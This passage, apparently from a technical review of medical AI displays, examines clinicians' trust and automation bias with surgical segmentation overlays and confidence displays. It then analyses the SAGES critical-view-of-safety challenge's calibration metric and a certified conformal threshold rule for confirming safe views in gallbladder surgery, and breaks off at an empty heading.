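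The AI performed worse on each successive clip, except for the last. On its best clip, median trust was 5.00 in both groups. On its worst, median trust was 3.00 with the enhanced interface and 3.67 with the basic one (p = 0.035). A useful warning should lower trust in bad outlines but not in good ones, and these results fit this pattern. But trust in the basic group also fell by 1.33 points between the best and worst clips, so clinicians noticed much of the problem without labels. The enhanced interface was associated with a further drop of 0.67.

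The labels may not have caused that further drop. The enhanced group also received an explanation of the model and information about earlier publications on it, which could have made them more alert to its mistakes. To separate the effect of the labels from that of the background information, the researchers would need four groups, given labels only, background information only, both, or neither. They could also give some participants labels that did not match the clips. If trust fell just as much on the worst clip, participants would be reacting to the presence of labels rather than their content.

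On the last clip, trust recovered by about the same amount in both groups but remained lower with the enhanced interface, at 3.67 compared with 4.33 (p = 0.019). If the AI's outline was good again by then, participants may have been carrying over distrust from earlier clips. If the published p-values are unadjusted, correcting for the three trust comparisons would lower the significance threshold to about 0.017, and neither difference in trust would be significant.

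Participants drew better outlines with the AI, but performance did not differ significantly between the groups on the best or the worst clip. When the AI was at its best, senior clinicians had a median Dice of 0.95 with the enhanced interface and 0.90 with the basic one, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.066). When the AI was inaccurate, the clearest difference was that scores varied less with the enhanced interface. The interquartile range, which spans the middle half of scores, was 0.07, compared with 0.21 for the basic interface (p = 0.004).

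A narrow spread can be good or bad. If the middle half of one group scored between 0.77 and 0.84 and the middle half of the other between 0.68 and 0.89, the first group would have fewer poor outlines but also fewer excellent ones. Near an artery, avoiding poor outlines probably matters more, so the narrow spread may be the study's most promising finding, but by itself it does not show how many poor outlines the enhanced interface prevented.

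### Automation bias and appropriate reliance

Trust is a feeling that clinicians report, whereas reliance is what they do with a display's advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, defines automation bias as the tendency to accept automated recommendations while disregarding contradictory information. For example, a surgeon might drill where the display has wrongly marked carotid as sella, or overlook an artery that the display has not marked.

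The effect can be large. The review describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which made the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

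Clinicians can also rely too little on good advice. One way to measure both errors is to record a clinician's answer before and after the advice and calculate two rates:

$$\text{Reliance on AI} = \frac{\text{clinician wrong at first, AI right, clinician switches to AI}}{\text{clinician wrong at first, AI right}}$$

$$\text{Self-reliance} = \frac{\text{clinician right at first, AI wrong, clinician keeps answer}}{\text{clinician right at first, AI wrong}}$$

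Appropriate reliance requires clinicians to have high rates of both accepting good advice that would correct their mistakes and resisting bad advice. A clinician who always ignores the AI scores 0% on the first and 100% on the second, and one who always obeys it has the opposite scores. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an online experiment with dermatologists, found a first rate of 10% (139 of 1,384) and a second of 86% (487 of 569).

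A display that simply made everyone suspicious of the AI would therefore raise self-reliance and lower reliance on correct advice. The trust study collected outlines from each participant with and without the AI, so the researchers could check whether the labels led to better changes by counting how often participants moved towards a good AI outline and how often they resisted a bad one.

Even that would miss some effects on decisions. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports an experiment in which residents assessed breast images alongside wrong AI risk estimates. In 19.4% of the cases that they categorised correctly, they still changed the patient's management to follow the AI. They chose the wrong category but the right management in only 4.3% of evaluations. A surgeon could likewise draw the sella correctly in a study but let a high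 confidence percentage influence how close to the artery to drill.

### When clinicians see confidence or uncertainty

Clinicians seem to respond to low confidence. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025), 28 clinicians diagnosed breast ultrasound images in five rounds of ten. They worked alone in the first round and saw the AI's diagnosis in the second. From the third round they also saw its probabilities, and later rounds added the tumour's location. When the highest probability was below 90%, clinicians' agreement with the AI was 0.19 points lower on a five-point scale than when they saw no probabilities (p = 0.005). Their trust was 0.16 points lower (p = 0.023), and they took longer to decide.

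The number may not fully explain this caution. Images with low AI confidence were probably harder for clinicians too, which would also make clinicians slower and more doubtful. The rounds always came in the same order, so practice or fatigue could also have affected the comparison. A probability of 90% or more did not significantly raise trust (p = 0.169), although the paper's abstract reports a substantial increase.

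The paper also concludes that high confidence reduced diagnostic accuracy through over-reliance, but its accuracy figures look inconsistent. The estimated change was −0.015 with high confidence (p = 0.020) and −0.087 with low confidence (p = 0.675), which implies standard errors of about 0.006 and 0.21. For trust, agreement and time, the two standard errors are nearly equal. Swapping the p-values would make them nearly equal for accuracy too, at about 0.04. The table may therefore have swapped values, in which case it is unclear whether accuracy fell with high confidence or with low.

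*Engaging with AI* (2025) reports a more positive result. When users saw the AI's confidence, they became more likely to follow correct advice and less likely to follow wrong advice. This can work only if the AI's confidence tends to be lower when it is wrong.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) tested a much less reliable system, which was right on only 12 of 21 X-ray examinations of the arm and hand. The 94 participants, who were radiographers and students, judged each examination unaided, then with a heatmap of the areas the AI had used, and finally with its diagnosis and a percentage confidence. When the AI was right, their accuracy rose from 49.2% to 62.6%. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell from 62.3% to 57.5%, and students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points. Only the rise was statistically significant.

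One of the wrong diagnoses had a confidence of 99.3%, while one of the correct ones had 83.6%. All participants saw the percentage together with the diagnosis, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. A small test in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) has the same limitation. Five medical experts classified blood cells with an uncertainty score beside each prediction, and they agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. The researchers had deliberately included wrong predictions with low uncertainty, which are the hardest errors to catch with a confidence display.

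Studies of uncertainty maps have concentrated on trust and speed. *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had nine physicians review AI outlines on MRI scans, some with an uncertainty map and some without. The map raised average trust from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 (p < 0.001) and shortened the review. But the researchers had chosen the 30 cases so that a third had relatively poor outlines. Trust should have fallen for those, and the overall average doesn't show whether it did. Duan and colleagues treat higher trust as a benefit, whereas the pituitary researchers treat lower trust in bad outlines as one. Without a measure of whether the physicians made correct decisions, it is unclear whether the rise reflects better judgement or unwarranted confidence.

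Uncertainty maps can also change clinicians' behaviour without them realising it. *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to auto-segmentation* (2025) describes four radiation oncologists who corrected AI outlines for prostate cancer treatment. With an uncertainty map, they worked faster and tended not to edit areas of low uncertainty. This saves time when those areas are correct but leaves any errors there in place. The oncologist whose edits changed most with the map did not report finding it helpful, so surgeons' stated preferences may be a poor guide to which display will influence them.

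### Comparing percentages, categories, maps and outline styles

Anything added to the screen takes up some attention, so even a plain overlay may impair surgeons' performance. In *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery*, a randomised study in which surgeons reviewed videos of real injuries, certified surgeons recognised the injury in one video less often with the overlay (70.4%) than without it (84.6%). The difference was not significant and came from an exploratory analysis, but distraction is a plausible explanation. Developers should therefore test a confidence display with experienced surgeons as well as trainees.

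A percentage takes up little space and can show small changes in confidence. Surgeons can read it faster beside the structure than in a legend, but they still have to remember what it refers to and decide whether it is high enough. It doesn't show where an outline is doubtful. It can also look more precise than the evidence behind it. The difference between 82% and 85% may mean nothing if the developer has validated the system on only a few patients.

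A category, such as "reliable" or "check", needs less interpretation. It also resolves the surgeon's question about a cut-off, if the developer has chosen the boundary for a particular step of the operation. But it loses detail. Outputs just above and just below the boundary look very different, and a barely acceptable output looks the same as an excellent one.

Categories are easier to validate than percentages when data are limited. If 100 independent outlines are split evenly among ten percentage bands, each band has ten cases. If nine of those ten are right, the 95% confidence interval for the true frequency runs from about 60% to 98%. With two categories of 50 cases each, 45 right out of 50 would give an interval of about 79% to 96%. Clinicians may also prefer simpler displays. The prostate study cites research in which radiation oncologists and therapists preferred a map with two levels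 of uncertainty to one with a continuous colour scale.

Of these formats, only maps can show doubt anywhere in the image, including over a carotid the model has not marked. But a map covers tissue the surgeon needs to see, and its colours may change with every frame. Rezaeian and colleagues found that stress was 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale when the display showed probabilities and the tumour's location than when it showed only a diagnosis (p = 0.015). When the display also showed areas of high and low confidence, the increase over the diagnosis alone was smaller and not significant, so more detail did not always mean more stress.

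One way to reduce clutter is to colour only the most uncertain areas. *Budget-Aware Uncertainty for Radiotherapy Segmentation QA Using nnU-Net* (2026) proposes showing either a fixed share of the image, such as the most uncertain 5%, or everything above a fixed level of uncertainty. A fixed share suits a doctor with limited time to check a scan, but during surgery it would colour 5% of the image whether the view was clear or full of blood. A fixed level seems better for live video because it would leave clear views mostly uncovered and colour more of the image as conditions worsened.

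Speed is another constraint on maps. A map based on a single run of the model adds little computation, but one that also reflects how unfamiliar the scene is often requires many runs. Duan and colleagues needed 4.2 seconds per case to run one model 30 times on a short stack of MRI slices, while the London system updates about every 42 milliseconds. Maps that need many runs are more practical for reviewing a recording after the operation, which is also where many of the surveyed surgeons thought visual displays would help most.

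The style of the outline could show where an edge is uncertain, for example with a solid line where the model is confident and a dashed line elsewhere. The surgeon would not have to look away or see through a layer of colour. But a dashed line could be hard to distinguish from a solid one that flickers or passes behind an instrument, and line style could not show uncertainty about a structure that has no outline. None of these experiments compared outline styles, so it is unknown whether surgeons would notice a dashed line in time.

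The timing of the display may matter as much as its format. Khan and colleagues suggest letting surgeons switch the overlay on and off, so that they can form their own opinion before seeing the AI's. Participants in the trust study and the X-ray experiment had to form their own opinion first, which may have protected them against anchoring. A surgeon who left the outlines on throughout an operation would lack that protection and could rely on the display more than those studies suggest.

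## The SAGES challenge: scoring calibration when experts disagree

The pituitary system outlines structures, and the surgeon decides whether the view is good enough to proceed. For gallbladder removal, several groups have built systems that assess the view.

### A safety check that depends on judgement

Surgeons usually remove the gallbladder, a small organ under the liver that stores bile, by keyhole surgery. They first clip and cut the two structures that connect it to the rest of the body, the cystic duct and the cystic artery. The worst error is to mistake the main bile duct for the cystic duct and cut it. Cosma, Molnar and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, put the rate of major bile duct injury at about 0.15–0.36% of operations, or 0.4–1.5% with lesser injuries and bile leaks included.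 According to *Automated Assessment of Critical View of Safety in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (2023), these injuries often triple a patient's risk of dying within a year.

To avoid this mistake, guidelines ask surgeons to establish the critical view of safety (CVS) before they clip anything. The CVS has three criteria. The hepatocystic triangle, which lies between the cystic duct, the common hepatic duct and the liver, must be clear of fat and fibrous tissue. The lower third of the gallbladder must be detached from the liver. Exactly two structures must be seen entering the gallbladder.

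The CVS suits an automated second check because most injuries begin with a misperception. Cosma and colleagues describe an analysis of 252 injuries in which a visual illusion was the primary cause in 97%. A surgeon who has mistaken one duct for another sees no reason to stop, so an independent opinion just before the first clip could help. There also seem to be many cases without a CVS for a check to find. *The SAGES Critical View of Safety Challenge* (Alapatt, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that surgeons can achieve the CVS in 90–95% of cases but often do so in only 10–15%, partly because they are overconfident.

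The criteria leave room for judgement. One expert may accept a triangle with a few strands of fat left in it, and another may want it cleaner. A system that gives a probability for a criterion therefore needs a target event that allows for disagreement, such as "an expert would judge this criterion met in this frame".

### 1,000 videos with three raters each

The Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES) organised a competition to build such systems. It collected 1,000 videos from 54 institutions in 24 countries, each showing the 90 seconds before the surgeon placed the first clip. Three raters from a pool of 20 assessed each video. They marked each criterion as met or not met in 18 frames, one every five seconds, and again for the whole video. They also gave one confidence rating per video, from 0 to 1. The competitors received 700 videos for training, and the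 organisers kept 300 for testing.

The organisers had selected the raters for their grasp of the protocol. Of 67 candidates who took an entrance exam, 27 reached the required 75% agreement with expert ratings, and 20 of those became raters. They still disagreed often. Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026), in *When accuracy hides risk*, count how many raters found all three criteria met in each video. Added together, their training and test counts give:

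| Raters who found the full CVS | Videos |
|---|---|
| None | 559 |
| One | 192 |
| Two | 121 |
| All three | 128 |

Of the 441 videos that at least one rater passed, all three passed only 128. The raters also split on individual frames. On 43% of test frames, at least one rater disagreed with the other two on at least one criterion. Alapatt and colleagues calculate the accuracy of an imaginary expert who sides with the minority whenever the raters split. This accuracy equals the share of frames on which the raters were unanimous, which was 82% for the detached gallbladder, 77% for the two structures and 73% for the cleared triangle.

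The videos leave out some of the hardest cases. The organisers required a clear view of the operation for the full 90 seconds, and they excluded operations in which the surgeon changed strategy because continuing was unsafe. The results therefore provide little evidence about cases with severe inflammation, or with the smoke and blood discussed in a later section.

### The tasks and the calibration metric

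Thirteen teams each submitted one system, which had to give a probability for every criterion using only the current and earlier frames. The organisers scored each system on three tasks.

The recognition task used mean average precision (mAP), which measures discrimination. For each criterion, the evaluator ranks all frames by the system's score and checks how many of those near the top meet the criterion, according to the majority of raters. A perfect ranking gives a mean of 100 over the three criteria, and random scores give roughly the percentage of frames that meet a criterion.

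In the robustness task, the organisers recalculated mAP on ten subsets of the test videos, which differed in features such as country, camera maker or use of a surgical robot. For each system, they discarded the lowest of the ten scores and reported the next lowest.

The uncertainty task was meant to capture what SAGES calls the subjectivity of assessment and the difficulty of annotation. Its metric was a Brier score, but with a graded target in place of the usual 0 or 1:

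$$y = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}\bigl(0.5 + (l_i - 0.5)\,c_i\bigr)$$

Here $l_i$ is 1 if rater $i$ accepts the criterion in that frame and 0 if not, and $c_i$ is that rater's confidence rating for the video. A fully confident rater contributes 1 or 0, while a rater with no confidence contributes 0.5 whichever label they give. The score is the average of $(p - y)^2$ over all frames and criteria, where $p$ is the system's probability. A system that matches every target exactly scores zero, even on frames where the raters disagree, so these scores are not comparable with ordinary Brier scores.

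The target combines how many experts accept the criterion with how sure they feel. Average confidence on the test videos was 0.58. If three raters with that confidence all reject a criterion, the target is 0.21. A display that showed 21% would be exactly right by this metric, but a surgeon would probably take it to mean that about one expert in five would accept the view.

### The results

The organisers compared the teams with LG-DG, an existing CVS system that they retrained on the challenge data.

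| Task | Baseline | Best result | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition (mAP, higher is better) | 59.05 | 69.09 (Farm, Stanford University) | +17.0% |
| Uncertainty (Brier score, lower is better) | 0.124 | 0.022 (theator, an Israeli company) | −82% |
| Robustness (mAP, higher is better) | 50.62 | 59.06 (SDS-HD, German Cancer Research Center) | +16.7% |

Alapatt and colleagues describe the middle result as a reduction of over 80% in calibration error, which means the typical (root-mean-square) distance between probability and target fell from about 0.35 to 0.15. This is a real improvement, but the baseline was very weak. The target can differ from 0.5 by at most half the raters' average confidence. On the test set, this confidence had a reported mean of 0.58 and standard deviation of 0.27, so a system that printed 50% for every frame would have scored about 0.10 or better, beating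 the baseline's 0.124.

The metric also gives surprisingly little credit for recognising the CVS. Suppose all raters have a confidence of 0.58 and always agree, and that 15% of frames meet the criterion. The target is then 0.79 for those frames and 0.21 for the rest. A system that classifies every frame correctly, with probabilities of 1 and 0, would score 0.044, while one that outputs 0.30 for every frame, regardless of the image, would score 0.043.

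Similarly, in the competition, the team CVS HUST had an mAP of 16.01, close to the lowest in the field, but its Brier score of 0.043 was better than the 0.058 of Farm, the best recogniser. Farm's probabilities tended to fall below the target. Alapatt and colleagues correctly interpret this as a lack of alignment with the experts' confidence. But the paper reports no Brier score or reliability diagram against the plain votes, so the result doesn't show that Farm's probabilities were a poor guide to how many experts would accept a frame.

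The recognition results are easier to interpret. The best systems did well on the cleared triangle and much less well on the two structures. Farm's average precision was 85.30 for the triangle and 56.65 for the two structures. Part of that gap probably reflects how common each criterion was, since raters accepted the triangle in 600 videos and the two structures in 413. Still, the two-structures criterion is the one most closely related to the fatal confusion between ducts.

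Alapatt and colleagues say the top systems are approaching expert level because they outperform a hypothetical expert who always sides with the minority. No real expert does that, but their figures allow a fairer comparison. An average rater agreed with the majority on about 92% of frames for the two-structures criterion, 91% for the triangle and 94% for the detached gallbladder. The best systems reached 90%, 89% and 92%. The raters had an advantage because their own votes counted toward the majority, so the claim looks reasonable for frame accuracy. However, most frames fail the criteria and are often easy to reject.

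SAGES's *Critical View of Safety (CVS) Challenge Summary Report* (2025) gives a more flattering figure of about 96% concordance between the winning team, theator, and the experts, but doesn't define concordance. In the paper, theator matched the majority on all three criteria in 75.6% of frames.

### Which methods went with better scores

Teams that did well on recognition also did well on robustness, with a rank correlation of 0.96. The correlation between recognition and the uncertainty task was only 0.38. The leading teams in recognition commonly combined several models, but only one of the top five teams in the uncertainty task did.

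The clearest pattern is that the eight teams that used auxiliary objectives took the first eight places in the uncertainty task. Auxiliary objectives are extra tasks a network learns during training, such as outlining the anatomy or predicting the raters' confidence. They may not explain the ranking, since the teams differed in many other ways and some of the eight did poorly at recognition. Training a network explicitly on uncertainty did not guarantee a top place either. Of the four teams that did so, theator and SDS-HD came first and third, while CVS HUST and mmll came sixth and seventh.

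SDS-HD's training labels suggest a simpler explanation for part of its success. The team replaced the average vote with a softened value to limit overconfidence. The softened values are close to the challenge's own targets, calculated here for three raters with the average training confidence of 0.64:

| Raters accepting | Plain share | Challenge target | SDS-HD training label |
|---|---|---|---|
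| 0 of 3 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 1 of 3 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

A network trained on the last column learns to output probabilities on nearly the scale that the metric rewards. Training on majority votes instead teaches the network to push its probabilities towards 0 and 1, which worsens its score even when every rater agrees with it.

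Another team, TUE-VCA, applied temperature scaling and finished eighth, with 0.052. As with clear and smoky views, one temperature can't suit every frame. Suppose a system gives 0.95 to a frame that two of three raters accept and 0.99 to a frame that all three accept. A temperature of 4.2 lowers the first value to 0.67, which matches the share of raters who accepted the frame, but it also lowers the second to 0.75, which is too low. The network has to learn to distinguish frames that raters disagree on from frames they agree on.

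### A majority label or a share of experts

Consider one frame in which two of three raters accept a criterion. One system gives it 0.67 and another gives it 0.95. The better answer depends on the target:

| Target | Value | Squared error at 0.67 | Squared error at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 1.00 | 0.109 | 0.003 |
| Share of raters accepting | 0.67 | 0.000 | 0.080 |
| Challenge target, all raters at 0.58 confidence | 0.60 | 0.005 | 0.125 |
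| Challenge target, accepting raters at 0.3 and the dissenter at 1.0 | 0.43 | 0.056 | 0.267 |

The system that ignores the dissenter looks almost perfect when scored against the majority label, while the other system looks almost perfect when scored against the share of raters who accepted the frame. In the last row, the target falls below one half even though most raters accepted the frame, because the one who rejected it was much more confident.

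The same happens with calibration over many frames. If a system gives 0.95 to each of 100 frames like this one, the raters' majority vote is "yes" on all 100, so the system appears slightly underconfident. But if a surgeon asked one rater, chosen at random, about each frame, the answer would be "yes" about 67 times. For a second opinion on whether to clip, the share of experts who say "yes" seems the more useful target, because it lets the display distinguish a contested view from a clear one.

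Majority labels also push recalibration in the wrong direction, as Tao and colleagues showed with their artificial dataset. Under simplifying assumptions, they show that the resulting error grows with the amount of disagreement. In a language task with 100 human labels per item, temperature scaling fitted to majority labels left an ECE of 10.55% against individual labels, compared with 3.22% when fitted to the full spread of labels. A more flexible correction fitted to majority labels did not fix the problem, leaving an ECE of 11.55%.

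Three votes are still weak evidence about any single frame. When a panel of three is drawn at random from 20 experts, it splits two to one in favour 39% of the time if ten of the 20 would accept the frame, and 42% of the time if 16 would. A two-to-one vote therefore barely distinguishes an evenly contested view from one that most experts would accept. Calibration to expert votes works because such errors average out over many videos, so a probability of 0.67 can be accurate for a group of frames even if no one knows the true level of support for any one of them.

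### What a frame's probability leaves open

Suppose a display shows 67% for each of the three criteria, and all three figures are perfectly calibrated to expert votes. The surgeon still can't tell from these figures whether the whole CVS has been achieved. If the same expert rejects every criterion, the other two experts accept the CVS. If each expert rejects a different criterion, no expert accepts the CVS, even though every criterion has a majority. A milder form of this disagreement occurred in 18 of the 1,000 challenge videos, where each criterion had a majority but only one rater found all three met.

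A single frame may not contain the evidence either. Of the 267 videos that achieved the CVS by majority vote on each criterion, Xiang and colleagues report that 78 had no rated frame in which all three criteria had a majority, perhaps because the surgeon showed different sides of the gallbladder in turn. A display therefore has to combine scores over time and determine when they justify telling the surgeon that the CVS is achieved. The challenge did not specify how to do this, and the next section describes one rule for it.

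Agreement among experts is also an imperfect measure of safety. The ratings record what experts thought of the view, not whether the patient's bile duct was injured. Cosma and colleagues found no study in which an AI system had reduced these injuries.

A good average over 54 institutions doesn't guarantee good calibration at any one of them. If one hospital supplied 30 of the 300 test videos and the system scored 0.058 there and 0.018 elsewhere, the overall score would still be 0.022. The robustness task could not detect this because it measured mAP, not calibration. The test set averages only 17 videos per country, too few for a useful calibration check in most countries. Even within the challenge, surgeons achieved the CVS in 29% of training videos but only 21% of test videos. A hospital that wanted to rely on the displayed percentages would have to ask several experts to rate a sample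 of its own operations and compare their votes with those percentages.

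## Confirm or keep verifying: a decision rule for the critical view of safety

The challenge systems produce three probabilities for every frame, but a surgeon about to place a clip needs one answer about the whole view. Xiang and colleagues propose a display with only two messages, one confirming that the surgeon has achieved the CVS and the other prompting the surgeon to keep verifying. All three authors work at Xiangshu MedTech, a company in Hangzhou. Xiang is also at Vanderbilt University in Nashville, whose Innovation Catalyst Fund supported the work.

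Their main concern is false confirmation, which happens when the display confirms the CVS but the expert panel rejects it. They call a challenge video sufficient if at least two of its three raters marked each criterion as met over the whole clip, and insufficient otherwise.

### From frame scores to a decision

Every second, a network estimates the probability that the view meets each of the three criteria. The system multiplies the three probabilities and converts the product $p$ into a score:

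$$z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad p = p_1\,p_2\,p_3$$

A product of 0.5 gives a score of 0. Multiplying the criteria makes a high score hard to reach, since three criteria at 0.8 each give a product of only 0.51.

A score can jump for a single frame, so the system uses the lowest score of the last three seconds. Suppose the threshold is 0.66 and the scores in six successive seconds are 0.2, 0.9, 0.3, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7. The first 0.9 has no effect because the scores around it are low. In the sixth second, the lowest of the last three scores is 0.7, so the display confirms the CVS.

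The case score is the highest of these three-second minimums in the 90 seconds before the first clip. If it reaches the threshold, the display has confirmed the CVS at some point in the video. Calibrating the case score already accounts for the display checking the view every second. But a display that ran throughout the dissection would need a new calibration, because a longer recording gives the score more chances to cross the threshold.

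All three probabilities must be high at the same time, which could be a handicap in the 78 sufficient videos in which no single rated frame had a majority for every criterion.

### Calibrating the average false-confirmation rate

Developers usually choose the threshold by conformal calibration, which limits how often the display confirms an insufficient video. They sort the case scores of insufficient videos and put the threshold where about 10% of them lie above it. Xiang and colleagues had 495 insufficient videos for this step and scored each with a version of the network that had not trained on it. For a 10% limit, the threshold is the 447th lowest score.

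If a new insufficient video comes from the same population, it is equally likely to take any of the 496 places in the combined ranking. Only 49 of those places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false confirmation is 49/496, or 9.9%. This holds however accurate the network is.

The 10% is an average, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) specifies that the average is taken over the calibration data as well as the new case. A hospital has only one calibration set and one threshold. With 495 videos, that threshold's true false-confirmation rate would usually be between 7% and 13%.

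In *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues extend the method to other kinds of error, such as the share of a polyp's pixels that an outline misses. They set a limit of 10% and repeated the calibration on 1,000 random splits of a set of colonoscopy images. The missed share averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results were roughly symmetrical around that average, nearly half of the splits exceeded the limit, though some of the spread comes from the limited number of test images.

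The average also covers every kind of insufficient video, easy or hard. For the CVS, this turns out to be the more serious problem.

### Why errors gather in disputed videos

Xiang and colleagues call an insufficient video disputed if exactly one of its three raters found the full CVS, and clear if none did. Disputed videos made up 135 of the 495, or 27%. The overall false-confirmation rate is a weighted average of the rates in the two groups, where $\pi$ is the disputed share:

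$$F_{\text{all}} = \pi\,F_{\text{disputed}} + (1-\pi)\,F_{\text{clear}}$$

Suppose there are 1,000 insufficient videos, of which 270 are disputed and 730 are clear. An overall false-confirmation rate of 0.10 allows 100 false confirmations. If the rate for clear videos is 0.06, they account for about 44 of the 100. The other 56 must come from the disputed videos, a rate of 56/270, or about 0.21.

If a better network halved the false-confirmation rate on clear videos to 0.03, and the developer then lowered the threshold to bring the overall rate back up to the allowed 0.10, the rate on disputed videos would rise to 0.29. The extra false confirmations would all be of disputed videos.

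This arithmetic doesn't explain why disputed videos should have the higher rate in the first place. The explanation offered by Xiang and colleagues starts from an assumption about how the panel forms. Out of a pool of 20 experts, some number would accept a given view, and the video itself determines that number. The three raters are then a random draw from the pool. For simplicity, the theory counts a video as sufficient when at least two raters accept the full CVS, which differs from the challenge's rule in only 18 videos. Simple counting then gives these probabilities:

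| Experts out of 20 who would accept the view | Chance that the panel finds it sufficient | Chance that it is disputed, if insufficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 15% |
| 4 | 9% | 46% |
| 10 | 50% | 79% |
| 14 | 80% | 91% |

Both chances rise with expert support. To confirm as many sufficient videos as possible for a given number of false confirmations, a developer should start with the videos that have the most support. But when the panel does reject one of these videos, the vote is usually two to one.

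The first main theorem shows that, among all video-based rules with the same overall false-confirmation rate, the one that confirms the largest number of sufficient videos also confirms the largest share of disputed ones. An ideal recogniser, which correctly determines how many of the 20 experts would accept each view, uses this rule.

The second theorem covers imperfect recognisers, which estimate expert support with random noise. If the developer adjusts the threshold to keep the overall rate fixed as the noise decreases, the display confirms at least as many sufficient videos and at least as many disputed ones, while its rate for clear videos does not rise. Better recognition therefore moves errors into the disputed group without making the average look worse.

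The panel assumption is plausible for the challenge but not certain. Alapatt and colleagues describe software that gave each rater 20 videos every two weeks and kept contributions balanced, but they do not say whether it assigned videos at random.

There is strong evidence that errors are concentrated in disputed videos. On the training videos, with the standard threshold, the display confirmed 21% of disputed videos and 6% of clear ones. The evidence that more accurate networks make this worse is much weaker. Across 11 networks, the more accurate ones tended to confirm more disputed videos (rank correlation 0.89), but they shared the same data and the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.03 to 0.92. On the test videos, the less accurate of two networks confirmed 12 disputed videos and the more accurate one confirmed 8. This is consistent with the theorem, which only compares recognisers when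 one is a noisier version of the other, because real networks also differ in other ways. Developers can't assume that a more accurate network will confirm more disputed videos, so they need to measure that rate for each network.

### The certified rule

The remedy that Xiang and colleagues propose, certified confirmation, gives each group its own limit. It works as follows:

1. The developer chooses a limit for every error rate and a level of assurance. Xiang and colleagues chose 10% and 90%.
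2. The developer lists the groups to protect. Theirs were all insufficient videos, the disputed ones, and the insufficient videos from each of three camera vendors and three countries. They added one group of sufficient videos, to limit premature confirmations, which come before the first rated frame where a majority accepted every criterion.
3. Starting with the strictest threshold, the developer counts the errors in each group.
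4. For each group, the developer calculates how likely it would be to see so few errors if the true rate were 10%. This is the group's p-value.
5. If the largest p-value is at most 0.10, the threshold passes and the developer tries the next lower one. At the first failure, the developer stops and keeps the last threshold that passed.

The p-value comes from the binomial distribution. For a group of $n$ videos with $N$ errors and a limit of $\alpha$, it is

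$$P = \sum_{k=0}^{N}\binom{n}{k}\,\alpha^k(1-\alpha)^{n-k}$$

To be 90% sure that the true rate of false confirmations is no higher than 10%, the developer needs a threshold that produces at most eight in the 135 disputed videos, an observed rate of 5.9%. Eight false confirmations give a p-value of 0.069, which passes, and nine give 0.122, which fails. The standard threshold produced 28 false confirmations, so it fails too.

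The disputed videos determined the final threshold of 0.66, or about 0.87 for each criterion if all three scores are equal. The next candidate threshold was 0.64, the case score of another disputed video.

The procedure applies the general method from *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021). A threshold is acceptable only if every group is within its limit, so the test uses the largest p-value, which represents the weakest evidence among the groups. If the developer fixes the order of the thresholds in advance and stops at the first failure, testing many of them requires no correction for multiple comparisons. If the calibration videos and future videos are independent draws from the same population, there is at least a 90% chance that the chosen threshold keeps every listed rate at or below 10%.

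Calibration is the only stage at which the developer needs to know which videos are disputed. In the operating room, the same threshold applies to every patient, which is essential because no panel is there to vote on the view.

Simpler changes to the standard method solved only part of the problem. Xiang and colleagues compared four ways of setting the threshold on the training videos:

| Calibration method | Disputed videos falsely confirmed | Sufficient videos confirmed on time |
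|---|---|---|
| Average limit on all insufficient videos | 20.7% | 33.2% |
| 90% assurance on all insufficient videos | 17.8% | 33.2% |
| Average limit on each group | 10.4% | 18.0% |
| Certified rule | 5.2% | 10.7% |

Greater assurance about the overall rate barely helped, so most of the problem comes from averaging over different kinds of video. Setting a separate average limit for each group removed most of the excess, with a smaller trade-off than the certified rule. However, any one calibration may be unlucky. When Xiang and colleagues recalibrated on 1,000 resampled versions of the training set, this method broke at least one limit in 32% of them, compared with 1.6% for the certified rule.

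### How many disputed videos a developer needs

The best possible result for a group is no errors at all. Only the first term of the sum is then left, and the p-value is $(1-\alpha)^n$. With an allowed failure probability of $\delta$, here 0.10, the threshold can pass only if

$$(1-\alpha)^n \le \delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

For a limit of 10%, 21 videos give 0.109 and 22 give 0.098, so the minimum is 22. Even one error raises the requirement considerably:

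| Limit on the error rate | Minimum group size with no errors | Minimum group size with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 38 |
| 5% | 45 | 77 |
| 1% | 230 | 388 |

If any protected group is smaller than the minimum size, no threshold passes and the display never confirms anything. The public dataset Endoscapes2023 has only 20 disputed videos among its development cases, too few for even a 10% limit. The challenge's training set has 135 disputed videos, enough for limits of 10% and 5% but not 1%.

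Xiang and colleagues consider a 10% limit lax for a check before clipping. Disputed videos made up 19% of the training set and 13% of the test set, so a developer who wanted a 1% limit would need roughly 1,200 to 1,800 videos, each with three raters. That is more videos than the whole challenge had, and it would be enough only if the display made no errors on the disputed ones. Datasets also have to keep the individual votes, because a consensus label doesn't show which videos were disputed.

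### The locked test

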